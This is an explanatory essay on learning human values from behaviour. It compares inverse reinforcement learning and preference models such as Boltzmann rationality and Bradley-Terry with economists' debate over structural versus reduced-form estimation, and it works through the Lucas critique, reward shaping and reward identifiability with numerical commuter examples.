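# Structural Assumptions and Data Efficiency in Learning Human Values

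## Rewards, human models and the assumptions that connect them

Reward learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that uses people's behaviour to try to work out what they want. Engineers often cannot write a good objective by hand, so they have a system infer one from behaviour such as the routes people drive, the corrections they make to a robot and the chatbot answers they prefer. Economists took up the same problem decades earlier, inferring preferences from the jobs people take and the cars they buy.

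In both fields, the inference requires a human model, which is an assumed rule for how a person with given values behaves. Before seeing the data, the researcher builds this model from structural assumptions, which are claims about how preferences and beliefs produce choices.

Such assumptions can reduce the amount of data needed, but they can also be wrong. A detailed human model rules out most explanations of behaviour in advance, so a few observations can be enough to choose among the rest. The fitted model also allows counterfactual predictions, which cover conditions not found in the data. A loose model rules out little and needs far more data. But the detailed model may be misspecified, meaning that the true process may not be among those it allows. More data of the same kind do not fix this problem and can make the learner more certain of a wrong answer.

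### States, actions and rewards

Researchers can describe a commuter's evening drive home as a Markov decision process. The state $s$ is everything that affects what happens next, such as her current junction, the traffic and the time. An action $a$ is a road she can take from that junction. The transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, the highway is usually clear but sometimes jammed. The reward function $r(s,a)$ is a numerical score meant to represent what she values, perhaps with 0.1 subtracted for each minute of driving and a bonus for a view of the river. Her decision rule $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability that she takes each action in each state.

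The value of a decision rule is the total reward it brings on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\,\middle|\, s_0=s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.73. Discounting matters when she decides whether to buy a bicycle, which costs money now and saves money later. It hardly matters on a half-hour drive, so the sums below omit it.

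Reinforcement learning solves this problem forwards, finding the decision rule with the highest value for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards, from observed behaviour to a reward that would explain it. IRL has been applied to real problems like the commuter's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the work in economics and machine learning, describes a project that fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The project improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

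### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

Those trips are demonstrations, or records of what people did. The other main source of data is pairwise comparisons, in which a person is shown two options and asked which is better. Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set. A person making a comparison chooses explicitly between the two items on the screen, while a driver giving a demonstration chooses implicitly from every route she could have taken. A demonstration therefore tends to carry more information. In the paper's example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal shows whether the person minds the rug, but not whether she cares about the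 goal. A demonstration is evidence on both, because the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal.

To get from a choice to a reward, the learner needs a formula. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C}\exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

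Here $C$ is the set of options and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better options. Suppose the commuter has three ways home, and the learner is comparing two hypotheses about her preferences.

| Route | Minutes | Reward if she likes the river | Reward if only time counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| River road | 25 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| City streets | 30 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

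If she likes the river and $\beta = 1$, the probability that she takes the river road is

$$\frac{e^{-1.5}}{e^{-2.0}+e^{-1.5}+e^{-3.0}} = \frac{0.223}{0.408} \approx 0.55.$$

At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random and the figure is one third; at $\beta = 5$ it is 0.92.

Bayes' rule then lets a learner infer what she values from the road she takes. If only time counts, she takes the river road with probability 0.31 at $\beta = 1$. A learner that began with even odds on her liking the river and saw her take the river road once would raise that probability to 64 percent. If the learner had assumed that she chooses more reliably, with $\beta = 5$, that assumption alone would have raised it to 92 percent after the same drive.

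For comparisons the standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))\big)}$$

If the river-loving commuter compares only the river road and the highway, the reward difference of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 of choosing the route with the higher reward. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options and $\beta = 1$. Under this rule, the odds between the two routes are the same as when city streets were also an option, a property that rests on axioms people can violate.

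Reward models are networks that score a language model's responses. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common objective for training them is based on the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The scores therefore have no absolute meaning, and adding 100 to the reward of every route changes none of the probabilities. The same text recommends treating Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a more complex process of human feedback.

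Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential rule for a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. Economists instead suppose that the commuter always takes her best road, but that "best" depends on things the observer misses, such as a traffic report on the radio. If these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the same formula results. A third derivation, common in IRL, gives the person a bonus for varying her behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the second and third accounts, with their scales matched, produce identical behaviour, so no record of states and actions can separate them. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help the commuter, because overruling her odd detour through the city would have made her worse off if it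 reflected a traffic report, but would have helped her if it was a slip.

### Where assumptions enter

Besides the exponential, a learner also assumes a form for the reward. Many methods take it to be a weighted sum of known features, $r = \theta^\top \phi$, where the learner knows the features $\phi$ (minutes, tolls, scenery) and estimates the weights $\theta$. Both *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) assume this when learning from people's judgements of language models. If people care about something the features omit, its influence on their choices distorts the estimated weights. Rewards that score single states and actions are also restrictive, because they cannot express a wish not to drive the same road every day of the week unless the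 state records past drives.

A person's choices also depend on their beliefs. A commuter who thinks the river road is still closed will avoid it no matter how much she likes the view. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that IRL methods that never explicitly model the environment make the same assumption implicitly. Some researchers try to estimate beliefs alongside rewards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) lists several such attempts in its review of learning from human feedback.

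When choices have later consequences, the learner must also model how the commuter plans. At each junction, it applies the Boltzmann formula to the reward of a road plus the discounted value of everything after it. This assumes that the commuter has worked out that value, though often nobody could. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many everyday decision problems are computationally intractable and that people rely on rules of thumb.

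Boltzmann rationality treats human errors as random, and as less likely the more reward they lose. Framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion instead push choices in a consistent direction, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that noise alone cannot account for human departures from optimality. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) nevertheless reports that a Boltzmann model can approximate many known biases well enough to improve reward inference, provided the learner estimates $\beta$ instead of fixing it. A lower $\beta$ makes the learner trust a biased choice less, but does not indicate the direction of the bias.

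The inference also depends on which options the learner assumes the commuter considered, which is easy to overlook. Suppose she takes the highway. If the learner assumes that she considered all three routes, this is evidence against her liking the river, and at $\beta = 1$ the probability that she likes it falls from 50 to 40 percent. If she has never heard of the river road, she chose only between the highway and the city streets, which score the same under both accounts, so her choice is no evidence either way. Jeon and colleagues identify this as a risk of implicit option sets, which nobody observes and the learner may therefore get wrong.

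Most methods pool data from many people and fit one reward, which assumes that everyone shares it. But reasonable annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, and some favour the longer or more confident one even when it is wrong.

Even if all of these assumptions are correct, the data might not determine the reward function. A reward function is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. Some failures of identification are harmless, such as being unable to recover the constant that drops out of the Bradley-Terry model, but others are harmful.

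### Structural and reduced-form models

Economists classify models by how much of the process behind behaviour they represent. A structural model represents the preferences, beliefs and constraints that generate behaviour. A reduced-form model, in current usage, summarises behaviour or effects without inferring the preferences behind them.

The term once meant something narrower: a structural model solved for its outcomes. Take a market in which buyers demand $Q = 100 - 2P + X$ and sellers supply $Q = 10 + P - Z$, where $P$ is the price, $Q$ the quantity, $X$ a shift in buyers' income and $Z$ a shift in producers' wages. Setting demand equal to supply gives

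$$P = 30 + \tfrac{1}{3}(X+Z), \qquad Q = 40 + \tfrac{1}{3}(X-2Z).$$

This second pair of equations is the reduced form. An analyst can estimate it from records of income, wages, prices and quantities without knowing the first pair, and it correctly predicts the effect of a rise in wages. If the government caps the price at 20, the reduced form no longer applies, because it relies on the price moving until the market clears. The first pair still applies. With $X$ and $Z$ at zero, buyers want 60 units and sellers offer 30, so there is a shortage.

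In *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, a lecture on the terminology, Haile (2021) argues that most current uses of "reduced form" are wrong or incoherent. He calls a feature structural if the analyst assumes it will stay the same under the change in question. This does not depend on complexity, and even a treatment effect from a randomised trial qualifies.

Rawat and Rust compare IRL to structural econometrics and imitation learning to reduced-form econometrics. In its simplest form, imitation learning fits the decision rule directly to pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the person has a goal. IRL infers the reward behind the rule. Given enough drives, an imitator will reproduce the commuter's habits very well. But if the bridge she always uses closes, the imitator has no examples to copy, while a system that has inferred how she trades travel time against scenery can plan a new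 route.

Their economic example is the Danish tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so there is almost no data on the effect of a large cut. A structural study estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. It predicted that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions. These predictions are only as good as the model's assumptions. Rawat and Rust make the same point about IRL: a driving reward that reflects the peculiarities of city traffic may fail on country roads, much as an imitator would.

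In reinforcement learning, the terms "model-based" and "model-free" describe whether an algorithm uses an explicit representation of the environment, as Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. They do not indicate whether the analyst has made structural assumptions about people, so the parallel does not extend to them.

### Two meanings of policy invariance

The word "policy" causes similar trouble. In reinforcement learning it means a decision rule, while in economics it means an intervention that changes the rules or environment people face, such as a tax or a price cap. "Policy invariance" therefore has two unrelated meanings, and both are relevant to learned rewards.

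In economics, a relationship is policy invariant if the intervention doesn't change it. The price cap, for example, changes the reduced form but not the demand equation above. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, traces the idea to the Cowles Commission, the research group that shaped mid-twentieth-century econometrics. Robert Lucas later based a critique of economic forecasting on the same idea.

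In the other sense, the best decision rule stays fixed while the reward changes. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that the optimal decision rule stays the same if we give each state an arbitrary number, called its "potential", and add to the reward for every move the potential of the state it leads to minus the potential of the state it leaves. Suppose the commuter gets a point for each kilometre she moves closer to home and loses a point for each kilometre she moves away. Leaving discounting aside, these points add up to the same total on any route from office to home, so her ranking of routes does not change. Engineers use such additions, known as reward shaping, to speed up training.

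This second kind of invariance is a problem for someone inferring a reward from behaviour, because many different rewards fit the same driving equally well. It also doesn't guarantee the first kind. Rawat and Rust show that two rewards can imply identical behaviour on today's roads but different behaviour once the roads change.

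## Economists' dispute over structural and reduced-form estimation

Economists have argued since the 1940s about how much theory to build into estimates of people's behaviour. Supporters of structural estimation want to estimate preferences and constraints, because these may stay the same when a government changes policy. Critics reply that the theory is often wrong, and they prefer randomised experiments or comparisons that resemble them.

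### Why a stable pattern can break

The case for structure rests on what economists call policy invariance. In *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, Heckman (2010) credits Leonid Hurwicz with the clearest statement of this idea. Hurwicz argued in 1962 that a relationship is structural only relative to a class of interventions that leave it unchanged. An equation can therefore be structural for one intervention and not for another. For example, the relationship between a product's price and how much of it people buy may stay the same under a price cap but change under a government campaign that makes people ashamed to buy the product.

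Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, used this idea to criticise the large forecasting models that governments were using to compare policies. People's decisions depend partly on their expectations, which depend on how the government behaves. An equation fitted to their past decisions will therefore change when the government changes its behaviour, even if it fitted those decisions perfectly.

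His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, producers sell the same good in many separate markets, and each sees only the price in its own. Suppose a baker finds that bread is selling for more than expected. If only the local price has risen, it pays to bake more. If all prices have risen together, it doesn't. The baker cannot tell which has happened and so attributes a share $w$ of the surprise to local conditions:

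$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of local price differences and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. Averaging over all markets gives

$$\text{output above trend} = w\,k\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation}),$$

where $k$ measures how strongly producers respond to a better relative price.

Let $k = 0.5$, $\tau^2 = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so that $w = 0.8$ and the slope $wk$ is 0.4. If inflation has averaged 2 percent and people expect that, output above trend is $0.4 \times (\text{inflation} - 2)$. An analyst who plots output against inflation will find this line, which implies that 7 percent inflation would hold output 2 percent above trend. But if the government aims for 7 percent and producers know it, expected inflation rises to 7 percent and the average gain in output is zero. Suppose the new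 policy also makes inflation more erratic, raising $\sigma^2$ to 4. Producers then learn to attribute more of a high price to general inflation, so $w$ falls to 0.5 and the slope to 0.25, even though the baker's technology and willingness to work have not changed.

The analyst could not have seen the problem in the old data, since Lucas points out that adding past inflation rates to the equation would not improve its fit. He also accepts that the big models forecast the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors, but he denies that this success was evidence of their usefulness for comparing policies. Lucas and Sargent (1978) make the same distinction in *After Keynesian Macroeconomics*. A reduced form is enough to forecast what happens if policy carries on as before, but comparing policies requires knowing which parameters will stay fixed.

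The errors can be large. Lucas examined a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier researchers had estimated its effect as if firms expected it to last forever. If the credit is usually absent for five years and then available for one, firms rush to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that, with plausible interest and depreciation rates, the credit's effect on investment would be about 4.5 times the standard estimate, though he expected a more realistic account of delays to lower that figure.

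The 1970s seemed to support Lucas. American models of the late 1960s implied that the country could keep unemployment at 4 percent by accepting 4 percent inflation, but in the 1970s inflation passed 10 percent and unemployment reached its highest rates since the 1930s. Oil prices also rose steeply that decade, so it is not a clean test of Lucas's mechanism. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve changed course to bring inflation down, and Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, looked for the shifts that the critique would predict. He found substantial evidence that the change had altered the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates, but little evidence of a direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982. Lucas's argument shows that a relationship can break, but economists have to measure how far and how fast it does.

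Sometimes there is no past pattern to extrapolate, as with a large cut in Denmark's registration tax on new cars. To predict the effects of such a cut, Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles*, estimated preferences from nearly 39 million observations of Danes keeping, buying and selling cars. Their model includes the used-car market, where cheaper new cars lower the value of old ones. In their simulations, cutting the registration tax and raising the fuel tax leads Danes to own more and newer cars but drive them less. The model fits the data well, but the data come from a country with a high tax, so the fit does not test the model's predictions about behavior under a low one.

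### The credibility revolution

Critics of structural estimation also had evidence. In "Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics" (1983), Edward Leamer attacked researchers for trying many versions of a model and reporting the one they liked. He proposed that they show the whole range of answers that different assumptions would give, which was often wide. Heckman cites surveys from the 1980s in which structural estimates of how taxes affect work were "sometimes absurd" and many estimates of how unions affect wages were implausibly large.

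Robert LaLonde (1986) tested such methods against an experimental result. The National Supported Work demonstration, a job-training programme, had randomly assigned applicants to training or a control group, so the difference in the groups' later earnings measured the effect of training. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard econometric corrections for differences between them and the trainees. His estimates typically differed quite a bit from the experimental one. He also doubted that a researcher could have used statistical tests to work out which estimate to believe.

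In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke described a "credibility revolution" in applied economics, which they credited to better research designs rather than better models. Economists had learned to run experiments, or to find natural ones in which an accident of rules or timing affects some people and not others. These designs let researchers estimate an effect without modeling how people make decisions.

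Heckman replied to LaLonde that the researchers had skipped a basic check. He and Joseph Hotz had returned to the same experiment in 1989 and tested each model against earnings from before the programme. A model that finds an "effect" of training on people who have not yet been trained has failed to make the groups comparable. The models that passed this check came close to the experimental result, which makes the failure LaLonde reported look less general. However, the check needs data from before the intervention, and a model that passes it may still fail afterwards.

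Michael Keane (2010) replied more broadly that all empirical work in economics, even a randomised trial, relies on theoretical assumptions, whether or not the researcher writes them down. If cautious people refuse to enter a trial, its result describes the less cautious, and a government that extends the programme to everyone may see a different effect. Natural experiments raise a similar problem. If a study uses a college subsidy to measure the return to education, its estimate applies to students who enrolled because of that subsidy, and a larger subsidy would draw in different students.

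In *Comments on: "Structural vs. atheoretic approaches to econometrics"* (Rust, 2010), John Rust agrees with Keane and adds that every model is false as a literal description. He would ask whether a model fits better and forecasts new data more accurately than its rivals, instead of asking "what if your model is misspecified?" That is a reasonable standard for a forecaster if the new data come from the conditions that matter, but the Phillips curve in Lucas's example would have met it on any data from the old policy regime.

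### Narrow questions and sufficient statistics

Jacob Marschak, a Cowles economist, had suggested a compromise between the two approaches in 1953. Many questions about an intervention can be answered by estimating only some combination of preferences and constraints that the intervention leaves unchanged. That combination is often easier to estimate than its parts. Heckman uses the name "Marschak's Maxim" for the advice to solve a well-posed problem with as few assumptions as possible.

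Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, illustrate the choice between structural and reduced-form estimation with working hours. An analyst can measure how hours respond to wages by using wage changes unrelated to workers' own choices, without learning how workers value leisure. To predict how hours would respond to a country's first income tax, with several brackets and rates, the analyst may need the full structural model, because workers would face trade-offs they never faced under past wage changes.

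The sufficient-statistics approach, which Raj Chetty surveyed in 2009, likewise estimates only what is needed to answer a question about welfare. The researcher writes down a structural model and derives a formula for the effect of an intervention on welfare. If the formula depends on only a few measurable responses, the researcher estimates those and not the rest of the model.

A tax on a single good shows how this works. Let $W$ be the total gain to buyers and sellers plus the tax revenue, $Q$ the quantity sold and $t$ the tax per unit. Buyers value the last unit at $t$ more than it costs to produce, so every unit that the tax discourages loses $t$:

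$$\frac{dW}{dt} = t\,\frac{dQ}{dt}$$

In a market with demand $Q = 100 - 2P$ and supply $Q = 10 + P$, 40 units sell at a price of 30. A tax of 6 reduces sales to 36, and adding up the losses as the tax rises from 0 to 6 gives $\tfrac12 \times 6 \times 4 = 12$. Someone who knew only that sales fall by two thirds of a unit for each unit of tax would get the same answer. A market with demand $Q = 70 - P$ and supply $Q = 2P - 20$ also gives the same answer, because it too trades 40 units at 30 before the tax and 36 after it.

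But buyers pay 2 of the 6 and sellers pay 4 in the original market, while in the alternative buyers pay 4 and sellers pay 2. The sufficient statistic therefore gives the total loss but not how it is divided between them. The formula also assumes that what people buy shows what it is worth to them. If some buyers are smokers who wish they could stop, the tax may do them good, but the fall in sales doesn't measure that benefit. And the response to a small tax may be a poor guide to the response to a very large one.

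### Forecasts checked against outcomes

The best-known success of structural forecasting involved the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway under construction in the San Francisco area in the early 1970s. Planners needed to know how many people would use it. They usually used a gravity model, which predicts the flow of travellers between two zones from the zones' sizes and the travel time between them. Such models did not work well for a kind of transport that did not yet exist.

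Daniel McFadden instead modelled individual travellers. He treated each way of getting to work as a bundle of attributes, such as cost and waiting time, and estimated how people traded these off using the exponential choice formula now used in IRL. He could then treat a new railway as one more option with known attributes. His team surveyed residents before BART opened and interviewed the same people afterwards. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of trips to work. As McFadden recalls in ACCESS Magazine, his team forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent.

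He adds that they were partly "right for the wrong reasons". The model overestimated how far people would walk to a station, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. It also overestimated how many people would keep using buses for the whole trip. The total came out right, but the same model would have been a poor guide for a planner deciding how much parking to build. The official forecast was also easy to beat. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* reports a 1989 study of ten federally funded American rail projects, whose forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65 percent on average.

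Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) used an experiment as a stricter test. Mexico's Progresa programme paid poor families if their children attended school, and the government had introduced it in some villages before others. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of schooling and family size using only families in the control group, who had received no payments. These families still differed in the wages their children could earn, and a payment for attending school works much like a cut in the wage a child gives up. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to predict attendance in the villages that received payments. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, judges the predictions reasonably accurate.

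He also describes two tests inside companies. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair (2011) modelled the effort of contact-lens salespeople and found that the best ones worked less once they reached a ceiling on commission. They designed a pay plan with no ceiling and a lower quota. The company adopted it, and revenue rose by 9 percent, or about $12 million a year. Rust and Sungjin Cho predicted that a car-rental company would earn more by keeping its cars longer and renting the older ones at a discount. An experiment at the company raised profits by more than the model had predicted, but the company kept its old policy.

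Rust concludes that there are "relatively few clearcut successes" and that the question is still open. His verdict carries some weight because he is a structural economist choosing favourable examples. He also looked for successes on the other side, but when he asked Charles Manski, a prominent sceptic about strong assumptions, for econometric work that had clearly improved policy, Manski could not easily think of any in empirical social science.

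### Whether preferences stay fixed

All of the successes above depended on the estimated preferences carrying over to the new conditions. Heckman wrote in 1999 that economic data had "not yielded many stable structural parameters" and that the track record of structural work was at best mixed. Better data or computers might improve that record, but Rust raises the more troubling possibility that no stable parameters exist.

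Rust's example is welfare benefits. In one study only 69 percent of eligible American families took part in a major programme, and economists make their models fit such figures by adding a dislike of stigma to people's preferences. But governments can change stigma, and Rust argues that American administrations have done so by portraying claimants as undeserving. A reform that both tightens the rules and shames applicants changes their preferences as well as their incentives. A model estimated before the reform includes the stigma at that time but can't predict how the reform will change it. Wolpin, whose own welfare models include a stigma term, accepted that some of their policy predictions would not be credible if the reform altered the stigma.

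Even preferences that never change can be hard to estimate if people anticipate the intervention. Lucas criticised forecasters for ignoring expectations, and structural models were meant to fix this. Chemla and Hennessy (2019), in *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, argue that the usual practice repeats the mistake, because researchers fit the model as if everyone expects current policy to last and then use the results to recommend changing it.

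A simple linear version shows what goes wrong. Suppose firms' observed behaviour is $m = u + ag$, where $u$ is the fixed quantity the researcher wants, $g$ is the change in policy that firms expect, and $a$ is their response to it. The researcher assumes $g = 0$ and so takes the estimate $\hat u$ to be $m$. The government then sets $g = c\hat u$, and firms foresee this. Substituting gives

$$\hat u = u + ac\,\hat u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat u = \frac{u}{1-ac}.$$

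If $ac = 0.5$, the estimate is twice the true value. If $ac = -1$, it is half the true value, and if $ac = 2$, it has the wrong sign. More data would not help, because the error does not come from sampling.

Chemla and Hennessy calibrated a standard model of corporate debt to the American tax cut of 2017. Interest on debt is tax-deductible, so firms that expect lower taxes have less reason to borrow. A researcher who assumes they expect no change will attribute their low borrowing to high bankruptcy costs, and in this example overstates those costs eightfold. The example illustrates how large the error could be but does not measure errors made in practice. It also assumes that firms foresee both the researcher's estimate and the government's response. The proposed remedy is to refit the model assuming that people expect the recommended policy, update the recommendation, and repeat until the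 recommendation stops changing.

### What carries over to learned rewards

Lucas's critique applies almost unchanged to reward learning, because a system that imitates a commuter fits an equation to her past decisions. Testing the system on other drives from the same months is like checking the Phillips curve against another year of the same policy. A test like Todd and Wolpin's is more informative. Researchers would fit the reward to drives from before a bridge closed, then check whether it predicts the routes people took afterwards.

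The lessons of the credibility revolution apply only partly to learning human values. A company can randomly assign users to one of two chatbots and learn which one causes them to return more often, without using a human model. But this measures an effect on behaviour, and a reward function is supposed to represent what people value. Inferring from users' choices whether returning more often was good for them requires assumptions about how those choices relate to their interests.

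Economics and reward learning differ most in how they use the estimate. Economists mostly use estimated preferences to forecast the effects of a few proposals, which people then debate. In reward learning, an algorithm searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose 1,000 routes are equally good, and the learner's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The errors largely cancel in the average, so a forecast of the average reward would be very accurate. But a planner that picks the highest-scoring route will choose one whose score is, on average, about 3.2 too high. This does no harm if the routes are equally good, but when they differ, the planner can choose an overrated bad route over a good one.

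The BART forecast shows how this would work with a structural model. Its errors about walking and buses offset each other in the total, but an optimiser using the same model to design stations would build too little parking and run too few connecting buses because of the error about walking. Marschak's maxim helps an optimiser less for the same reason. Choosing between two finished chatbots requires only the difference in their average reward, but training one requires scores for every response it might produce, including many unlike any that people have judged. An optimiser also has to choose between rewards that explain the same behaviour, which a forecaster may never need to do. Sufficient statistics are most useful for small changes to an existing system, but training can move a system far from the conditions in which its data were collected.

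Some applications don't need a reward that meets the economists' standard. Rawat and Rust note that economists estimate preferences mainly to evaluate new policies, whereas IRL researchers mainly want to train agents from expert demonstrations. If the expert is skilled and the task stays the same, a reward that is wrong about the expert's motives can still produce a competent agent.

Chemla and Hennessy's problem also varies with the setting. A paid annotator comparing two chatbot answers has little reason to think about how the developer will use the comparison. A viewer who knows that one click will fill her video feed with similar clips may avoid clicking on something she would enjoy, and a learner that doesn't account for this will infer that she dislikes it. Rust's stigma example has a counterpart in recommendation systems, which may change what people want. Such a shift in preferences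 spoils an economist's forecast, but causing one may be the easiest way for an optimiser to raise its score.

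## What behaviour cannot reveal without assumptions

Even with a record of every drive a commuter will ever make, a learner could not work out her reward function without further assumptions. Her choices show that a road attracted her, but not whether she liked the road itself or something it led to later. Researchers can often tell which of these she liked by assuming a little more or by watching her in a second environment. Her choices also don't show whether she chose well, and watching her for longer does not help researchers tell her values from her mistakes.

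### Rewards that fit the same choices

Assume for now that she follows the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, and that the learner knows her discount factor and the transition probabilities. The long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma E[V(s')\mid s,a], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)$$

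$V(s)$, the value of being in state $s$, is a smoothed version of the highest $Q$ available there. She takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s) = \exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$, so for any two actions

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

Choice probabilities therefore determine only differences in long-run value, as Rawat and Rust point out. The river-loving commuter takes the river road with probability 0.55 and the highway with probability 0.33. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is about 0.5, which is the difference between her rewards of −1.5 and −2.0.

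Adding one constant to every reward does no harm, but the learner could also be wrong by a different amount at each junction. In a town with 100 junctions and three roads out of each, the learner has 300 rewards to find. The three probabilities at a junction must sum to one, so the drives supply only 200 independent numbers, one too few at each junction.

Call the missing number $h(s)$. Whatever values it takes, the reward

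$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma E[h(s')\mid s,a] - h(s)$$

fits the drives as well as the true one. To check this, suppose that the value of each state under $r_h$ is $V(s)-h(s)$. The long-run value of an action is then

$$r_h(s,a) + \gamma E[V(s')-h(s')\mid s,a] = Q(s,a) - h(s).$$

Every action at $s$ loses $h(s)$, so the gaps between actions stay the same, and so do the choice probabilities. The smoothed maximum also falls by $h(s)$, which confirms the supposition.

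This is the reward shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, with $h$ as the potential. Kang also gives the converse, which he credits to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). Under this human model, if the discount factor and transitions are fixed, any two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by a term of this kind.

Setting $h$ equal to $V$ gives $r_h(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = \log\pi(a|s)$. A learner could therefore skip the inference and set each action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the commuter takes it in that state. This estimate fits her behaviour perfectly, but it only restates that behaviour on a logarithmic scale. It also gives every state a value of zero, since the probabilities sum to one and the logarithm of one is zero, as if she took each road for its own sake and had no destination in mind.

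### When the road changes

For example, a commuter reaches a fork where the left road leads to a swimming pool worth 10 to her and the right road leads to a café worth 1. Turning itself has no reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning left is worth 9 and turning right is worth 0.9, and she turns left 99.97 percent of the time.

Let $h$ be 10 at the pool and zero everywhere else. The shaped reward is then 9 for turning left and 0 on arrival at the pool, and its predictions at the fork do not change. Suppose the council then diverts the left road to a car park worth 0.

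| | True reward | Shaped reward | Log choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 0 | 9 | −0.0003 |
| Arriving at the pool | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning right | 0 | 0 | −8.1 |
| Arriving at the café | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of left minus right, before the diversion | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Value of left minus right, after the diversion | −0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Under the true reward, turning right is now better (0.9 against 0), and she turns right 71 percent of the time. Under the shaped reward, turning left is still better (9 against 0.9), so the learner predicts that she will almost always drive to the car park. The log-probability estimate leads to the same mistake. All three rewards fitted every drive before the diversion, so no test on those drives could have distinguished them. As in the Lucas critique, a pattern in past behaviour stopped holding when conditions changed, and here the learner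 had mistaken that pattern for a preference.

### What restores identification

One remedy is to assume that the learner already knows the reward of one action in every state. Economists call this an anchor action and usually set its reward to zero. The long-run value of the anchor $a_s$ is then just the discounted value of what follows it. Combining this with the formula for choice probabilities gives

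$$V(s) = -\log\pi(a_s|s) + \gamma E[V(s')\mid s,a_s].$$

$V$ is the only unknown in this equation, and Kang proves that the solution is unique. The learner can then calculate $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \log\pi(a|s)$ for every action and subtract the discounted expected value of the next state to get the reward.

Suppose that at another pool the commuter can either swim or go straight home, and going home has a reward of zero and ends the trip. If she goes home 12 percent of the time, the value of reaching the pool is $-\log 0.12 = 2.12$, and swimming is worth about 2. At the fork before the pool, she can turn towards it or go home. Reaching the pool is worth $0.9 \times 2.12 = 1.91$ at the fork, which alone would make her turn 87 percent of the time. If she turns 95 percent of the time, the turn itself must have a reward of about 1, perhaps because the road is pretty.

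The anchor needs to be plausible. Rawat and Rust describe a good candidate from a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people reading serial fiction online. The anchor is the choice to stop reading, which has a reward of zero and is followed by no further choices. Fixing this reward let Lee and colleagues separate the pleasure of a chapter from the wish to find out what happens next, and simulate where a publisher should put its paywalls. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that knowing the average reward of some reference behaviour in each state is also enough, even if the learner doesn't know the reward of any particular action. A separate dataset that records rewards directly could supply this average.

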